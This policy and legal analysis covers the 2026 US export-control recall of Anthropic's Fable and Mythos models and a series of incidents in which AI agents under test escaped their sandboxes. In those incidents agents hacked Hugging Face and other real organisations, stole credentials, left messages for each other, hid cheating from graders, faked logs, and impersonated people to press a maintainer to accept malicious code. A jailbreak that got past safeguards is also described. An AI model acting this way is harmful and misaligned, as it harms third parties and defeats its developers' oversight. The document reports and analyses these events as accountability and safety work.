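Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI policy on June 10. He called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found too risky, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

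Two days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's filing.

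The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. A company that knows only a name, an email address and a payment card can't easily tell a French student in Boston from an American one. Business customers would also have had to check their own staff. Anthropic pulled both models for everyone within hours.

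The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that this could keep the company's researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

### Two accounts of the cause

The letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. The letter gave no evidence for this risk. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser.

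Sacks said that a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He described the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

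Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. In its statement on the night of the letter, it argued that such a finding did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later confirmed that the report had come from researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors and a supplier of its computing power.

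On July 1, Anthropic (2026) reported that every model it tried could reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The models included GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards normally block as a precaution, but none of the abilities specific to Mythos.

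Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it had used, and anyone could use several of them to repeat the test. The government has published nothing comparable. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also supports Anthropic's point about consistency, because no government took that model off the market.

The comparison shows that other models could match the examples in Amazon's report, but officials may have feared that someone could extend the same technique to more dangerous requests. If they had evidence for that, they did not make it public.

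### Whether access to a model is an export

Export lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had often sent such letters privately to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the method is not new but that the breadth of this letter is unprecedented.

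Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, a regulation on military-intelligence uses, covers only users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for a ban that also applied to Canadians and Japanese. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits a broad ban better because it covers the technology regardless of who uses it.

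Both provisions still require an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights, the rule would probably apply. An ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights.

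Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release of the model. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

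The government's best reply involves distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models, so it would have trouble arguing that access gives away none of the technology. But the regulations exclude finished computer programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a program to its source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

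Rozenshtein suggests another legal argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build such software might therefore itself be an export. This theory would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. To defend the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

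Anthropic also had a possible exemption, because the rules exclude software that is already widely available. This exemption might have helped Fable, which was on general sale, more than Mythos, which only vetted organisations could use. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 and made the related argument that an AI model's output is protected informational material.

### How the controls ended

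Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, two weeks after the first. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, and allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model again. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. The more restricted model therefore came back first, while the version with more safeguards stayed offline. This makes some sense if the aim was to get the strongest tools to defenders, but the jailbreak that started the dispute concerned Fable.

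The letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and found that suitable safeguards against diversion were in place. It also said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

BIS lifted the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return gradually and that Mythos 5 was cleared for US organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Nobody outside the negotiations knows exactly what Anthropic promised in return, or whether it could refuse a later request without receiving another letter.

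### A licence requirement in all but name

The June 2 order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but Lutnick's letter required a licence. The two did not formally conflict, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models. The order left powers under other laws intact, and Commerce used one of them. The distinction had little practical value for a company deciding whether to cooperate. It could decline a review that had no power to stop a release, but a different department could shut down its model on a Friday evening without publishing a standard or holding a hearing.

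*Kicking the Tires* argues that the president probably cannot force companies into testing without Congress. The episode also qualifies that argument, because officials can use export law to pressure a company into cooperating even though the law doesn't let them demand a test. Anthropic made its commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" two weeks into a ban on its best products.

There is still a serious case for the power. Writing a regulation with the usual public notice and comment takes months, while a working jailbreak can spread in a day. Congress gave Commerce authority to move quickly on emerging technology, and Rozenshtein judged the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Publishing the reasons for an emergency order may also reveal how to get past the safeguards. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had already turned down a chance to solve the problem without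 an order. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though it wants Congress to create a fair and open process based on technical facts.

R Street Institute objects that export controls suit software poorly because they depend on physical goods that inspectors can trace. That is true of a model whose weights anyone can copy, but less convincing for Fable and Mythos, which ran on servers Anthropic controlled. The ban took effect within hours, and enforcement was the only part that worked smoothly.

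The lack of a standard is harder to defend. Urgency may excuse an order without reasons on the first night, but Commerce had two weeks before its second letter to explain what level of risk had justified the ban and how another company could avoid one. Just Security recommended such public guidance. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter of June 18, warned Lutnick that his action raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

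Without a standard, people looked for other motives for the ban. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, but they could have answered that suspicion much more easily if they had a published test that applied to every developer.

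The ban also took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the ban hurt defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. If other public models could do what the Amazon researchers had shown, attackers lost much less from the ban than defenders did.

### The framework of August

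Officials completed the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the finished framework. They could not scan or photograph it, so even the companies it was written for had to work partly from memory.

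Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open-weight models and is not to be read as restricting them once they are released.

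During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge, so a company would have no obvious contact if, for example, the NSA and the Treasury disagreed about its model.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the test results more useful, because they apply to a model close to the one customers will get. This timing also means a company may run a model internally for months before the government sees it.

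In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9, one person said the definition amounts to officials telling companies "you know what I mean". It is much less precise than the measured threshold in the June order. The classified benchmark may supply that precision, but a company can find out only by asking the government. The article adds that the final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release.

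### The dispute over secrecy

The order classified the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House gave Semafor no reason for withholding the framework, although officials had told companies they planned a public event to promote it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

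There are plausible reasons for keeping some of the document private. A description of where the government stores unreleased models and who can open them would help a spy. Companies may also speak more freely about weaknesses if the terms of the conversation stay confidential. Neither reason explains why the public can't read the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners. The government had also shown the document to more than ten competing companies, so it evidently did not consider all of it a security secret.

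Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the process.

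Their letter makes three main objections. A process that gives officials first access to powerful models also gives them influence over who else gets access, and the public can't hold them to account for decisions it can't see. Rules known only to the largest companies may disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and help the leaders stay ahead. Finally, Congress was writing its own AI legislation without full access to the existing system.

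The second and most practical objection is that companies absent from the meetings may not join because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, as people in the industry told Semafor. A voluntary scheme works only if companies choose to join, and secrecy makes that choice harder for newcomers than for OpenAI or Google.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to enforce four requests under the Freedom of Information Act. It had asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Three weeks after the requests, no agency had produced a record. The group wanted the documents by September 30, in time for the debates in Congress and California.

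### What is known of its use

The government was already using the idea of trusted partners before it had finished the framework. In late June, OpenAI agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 models at first to partners vetted by the government, though no public order required this. Officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fable was still offline when OpenAI agreed, so the company had a recent example of what might happen if it refused.

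Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the result was a "soft compliance" system. She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. Adam Thierer of R Street went further and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A company that declined the review would break no rule in the order, so Thierer's phrase overstates the framework's legal force, though it describes the pressure well.

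Protect Democracy told the court in September that new models were already going through the review. Eight days later, a White House official told Axios that work with companies on implementation was continuing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on September 10 that the text was still unpublished. Both the court statement and the official's account could be true if officials were reviewing models while they settled the procedure. People in the industry still had basic questions, including whom to contact, who would examine their models and which models the government wanted to see.

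## July to October 2026: models break into real systems during tests

The White House framework covered models that were nearly ready for release, but the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during training and testing. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in the worst break-in. In each case, the model was working on a task that a developer or an outside tester had set.

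### Warning signs from May to early July

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion traces the behaviour back to the spring. On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for another way to complete it, and tried but failed to break into an internal service that supplied it with software. Four days later, a different agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board.

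On May 26, agents reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed around the same time. The same day, other agents found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed online and used them to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

A month later, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued until the service crashed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered how much control the agents had and took the service offline. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, told the software's maker about the flaw and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet by July 8.

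The technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is an understatement, because OpenAI had known since July 5 that models under test had taken over one of its own systems, and it resumed the same kind of test two days later. Its responders fixed the flaw and moved on, roughly as they would have after a human break-in. But the intruders were OpenAI's own models, and the company was about to give them the same tasks again.

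### The intrusion of July 11 to 13

The agents were again running ExploitGym with the filters off, so that OpenAI could see the models' full hacking ability. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale with its safeguards on. The other, used by only a few employees, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model carried out most of the intrusion.

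After leaving the test environment, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They got in by using other people's exposed credentials and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 "workers", which process datasets that users upload, and gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after running code on the first one. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. One agent also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product.

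The incident also affected other organisations' users. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had entered four accounts on four outside services during the incident, as well as a few accounts during other evaluations. The models used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and stage files, used another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. According to the technical report, an agent also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

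Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for stealing an answer or tampering with the systems around them, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

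### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, with the help of its AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. It had reported the incident to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists.

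Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own models were responsible. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' involvement on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, and admitted it publicly the next day.

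In its July 21 statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and published an account of it. OpenAI also described the second model as "pre-release", but a week later called it an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference could matter under laws whose duties depend on whether a model is released.

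Hugging Face followed with a 23-page analysis, to which OpenAI contributed, as Fortune (2026) reported on July 29.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on July 23. That day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found Claude models had broken into three real organisations, beginning in April.

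All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises that involved the outside assessor Irregular. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual filters were off, although the models kept their safety training.

The most serious case involved Opus 4.7, a publicly released model. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop.

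Mythos 5, a restricted model, published a malicious software package on a public site for programmers. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The third model, an unreleased research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

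Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. By September 9 it had found a fourth incident after scanning 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four came from the same partner's tests.

Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) points out that there was no indication Claude had been trying to cheat, and that it did not use previously unknown flaws. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the model behave as its developer intends). By the end of August, it was describing them as both. The second account is more convincing, because the false statement in the prompt explains why Claude started attacking real systems but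 does little to explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real.

### A government tester has the same problem

UK AISI found a case in its own tests on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. The team stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the limits of the task, in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately given the models internet access.

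In the worst sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

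The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the discovery, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute also notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such an action, compared with one of the 35 with Sol. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the difference doesn't establish that Mythos is generally more dangerous. Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to conclude that they could solve the task only by going outside its limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts can't fully explain the actions.

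### Australian government systems

OpenAI's wider review found older incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the main one to June 18, when an agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent gained access to both public and non-public files. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records and described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

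The agent was supposed to look up statistics for an internal evaluation unrelated to hacking, so tighter rules that applied only to hacking tests would not have covered this case.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell Australian officials until September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. It sent the notice to a general email address, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Albanese made the breach public later that month and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way the company had given notice. On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its response. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian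 government websites* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed a second Australian case on October 2. A model had extracted unpublished summary statistics from a fire-history service run by the New South Wales parks agency. The results OpenAI reviewed contained no personal information. State officials believe the extraction also happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell them until October 1.

### Anthropic's report of October 9

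Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour on real websites. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others it submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

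One of them became public anyway. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small public model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, more than eleven weeks later.

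The false tip could have wasted investigators' time or misled a victim's family, but submitting it wasn't a break-in, because anyone can use the form.

### How the cases compare

| Case | When it happened | Models | Known effect | Who found it | When those affected were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Unreleased OpenAI research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Administrator access; theft of credentials, private code and data | Hugging Face, that week | July 20, after it had found the intrusion itself |
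| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, unreleased research model | Theft of credentials; access to several hundred rows of live data | Anthropic, July 23–24 | July 27 |
| UK AISI's test | July 25–28 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts to plant malicious code and deceive people; no known harm | UK AISI, July 28 | Before the institute published its report |
| Services Australia | June 18 | OpenAI model | Access to non-public statistics and file names | OpenAI, August | September 10 |
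| New South Wales fire data | June, according to the state | OpenAI model | Extraction of unpublished statistics | OpenAI, in its later review | October 1 |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | False tip, marked as spam | Anthropic | October 7 |

The Hugging Face case was by far the most serious. The agents defeated the barriers around their test environment, worked together for days and took control of a company's live systems. Anthropic's three incidents were the next most serious, because Claude took real credentials and reached live data, though through a connection left open by mistake. UK AISI's case did little known damage but involved the most deliberate deception of people outside the test. The Australian breaches exposed less sensitive information, and the worst part was arguably how long OpenAI took to report them.

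The models involved ranged from unreleased prototypes to a small public model. A rule that covered only unreleased models, only the most capable models, or only hacking tests would miss some of these cases.

In most cases, the affected organisation learned of the incident from the developer. If a developer doesn't search its records, it and its victims may never discover similar incidents. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Until they do, the number of incidents each company has disclosed is a poor guide to whose models are safest, because a company that searches thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't.

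### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed from its research environment the service that the agents had misused. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. High-risk tests must now run on isolated virtual machines with no direct or indirect internet access, behind two independent layers of network controls. The second layer is there because the July failure began with a single supporting service.

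OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. The monitoring had mainly covered internal coding work. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the June alert had reached staff too, and they let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than getting a warning sooner.

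Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers working with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, and watch each run live. Prompts must forbid internet access instead of stating that there is none, so that a model that finds a connection has still been told not to use it.

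Both companies are also trying to remove flawed training tasks that reward cheating. To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is fairly strong evidence that bad training tasks can produce the behaviour, though Anthropic does not believe they were the only cause of its incidents.

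UK AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its simulated networks, and its testers must now justify giving a model internet access. All three organisations asked for outside reviews involving METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

Most of Anthropic's August measures concerned hacking tests and training, while the Philadelphia tip came from routine web tasks. The tip predates those measures, so it doesn't show that they failed. In October, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Cutting off access protects other people's websites, but it makes it harder to find out how a model behaves on the real internet before customers use it there.

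## August to November 2026: which reporting and security duties the break-ins triggered

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026, but it may have had no legal duty to report the intrusion to any authority in the United States. It probably had one in Europe, though lawyers disagree. The table applies each set of rules to the case. OpenAI's deadlines run from July 20, when it confirmed that its own models were responsible.

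| Rule | Who would report | Did a duty arise? | Deadline | Is a report known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI | Probably not, and state officials say no | August 4, if it did | No, but reports are confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI | No, because it takes effect in January 2027 | None | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | OpenAI | Disputed, but probably yes | July 25 under the code; "without undue delay" under the Act | OpenAI told the AI Office, on an unknown date |
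| US executive order of June 2 | Nobody | No | None | No |
| CAISI testing agreement | OpenAI | None known, but the full terms are not public | None known | OpenAI told some US authorities, which it did not name |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Hugging Face | Only if personal data was affected | 72 hours after Hugging Face knew this | No |
| EU network security law (NIS2) | Hugging Face | Only if the law covers the company and the incident was significant | First warning by July 17 at the latest | No |
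| US critical-infrastructure reporting law | Hugging Face | Doubtful | 72 hours, if it applied | No |

### Why California says no report was due

SB 53 requires a report only for a critical safety incident, and three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The intrusion did not kill or injure anyone, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Even if the agents' behaviour amounted to a loss of control, that category applies only when someone is hurt.

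The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get past the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the facts known in July against each of the category's conditions and found it uncertain whether each one was met.

In July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside review published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, but SB 53 requires only deception "against the frontier developer", and false logs can mislead a company's monitoring even if no person reads them. The law's deception condition now looks much easier to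 meet.

The category excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too broad, because ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running, has models write exploits and was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

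The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial loss to be far from the mass harm in the statute. However, a regulator could have made a respectable argument for requiring a report, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that no person supervises and models that evade their developer's control, and both happened here. About 700 agents helped attack a company whose platform serves more than 18 million developers, and malicious code on such a platform could spread very widely.

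Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this intrusion didn't meet the threshold.

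If a duty did arise, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If discovery is dated to July 20, the deadline was August 4. If it is dated to July 5, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, the deadline was July 20. Snow's statement suggests that OpenAI filed nothing, but a company can always report out of caution. The reports are confidential, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

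State senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill's definition of a safety incident required no injury and included a model acting on its own without a user's request. The developer would have had 72 hours to report such an incident. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed much the same point.

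Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether a risk has increased, without first investigating. The state needs a report to investigate, but under SB 53 the company does not have to report until it has reached a conclusion on both questions.

### Two California duties that need no injury

Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. On the normal three-month schedule, at least one of OpenAI's summaries was due between the intrusion and early December. The public can't find out whether it mentions the case, or in how much detail. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that has made none could have nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a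 reporting duty to assessments without setting minimum standards for them gives companies a reason to assess less.

SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own published framework. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not. The accusation concerns releases after the summer, not the intrusion. It may be easier to prove than a missed incident report, because the attorney general would only have to compare what OpenAI promised with what it published.

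At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### New York and the federal arrangements

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. It takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it will change less than that deadline suggests. As Arnold and Llerena point out, New York and Illinois both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI could raise the same doubts in all three states if the same intrusion happened in 2027.

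Neither federal arrangement filled the gap. The June 2 executive order set up a voluntary review of models' hacking abilities before release, but officials had not finished its framework when the intrusion happened. They were already working with OpenAI on a repeatable release process during the limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, according to noze's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Those talks concerned which customers could use Sol. OpenAI's own staff could still run it with the filters off, alongside a research model that the company never planned to release and so had no reason to submit for review.

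Officials have not said that OpenAI's agreement with CAISI requires the company to report accidents, though they have not published the full text. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. CAISI may have been one of those authorities.

### Whether it was a serious incident in the EU

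The intrusion might fit two kinds of harm in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Stolen code and credentials could count as serious harm to property, and access to personal data could breach EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Neither is certain, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents is for a separate reporting duty, which Article 73 sets for high-risk AI systems.

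Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), concluded from the facts known on July 23 that the answer depended on consequences still under investigation. By October, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) had argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones might not be.

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports the same conclusion, because its five-day reporting deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Most people would call it a serious breach when an intruder has administrator-level access and stolen production credentials. The deadline would then be July 25, or July 24 if the July 19 alert already gave OpenAI good reason to suspect its models.

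OpenAI did inform the AI Office, according to Herbosch. The date is not public, so nobody outside can say whether it met the deadline.

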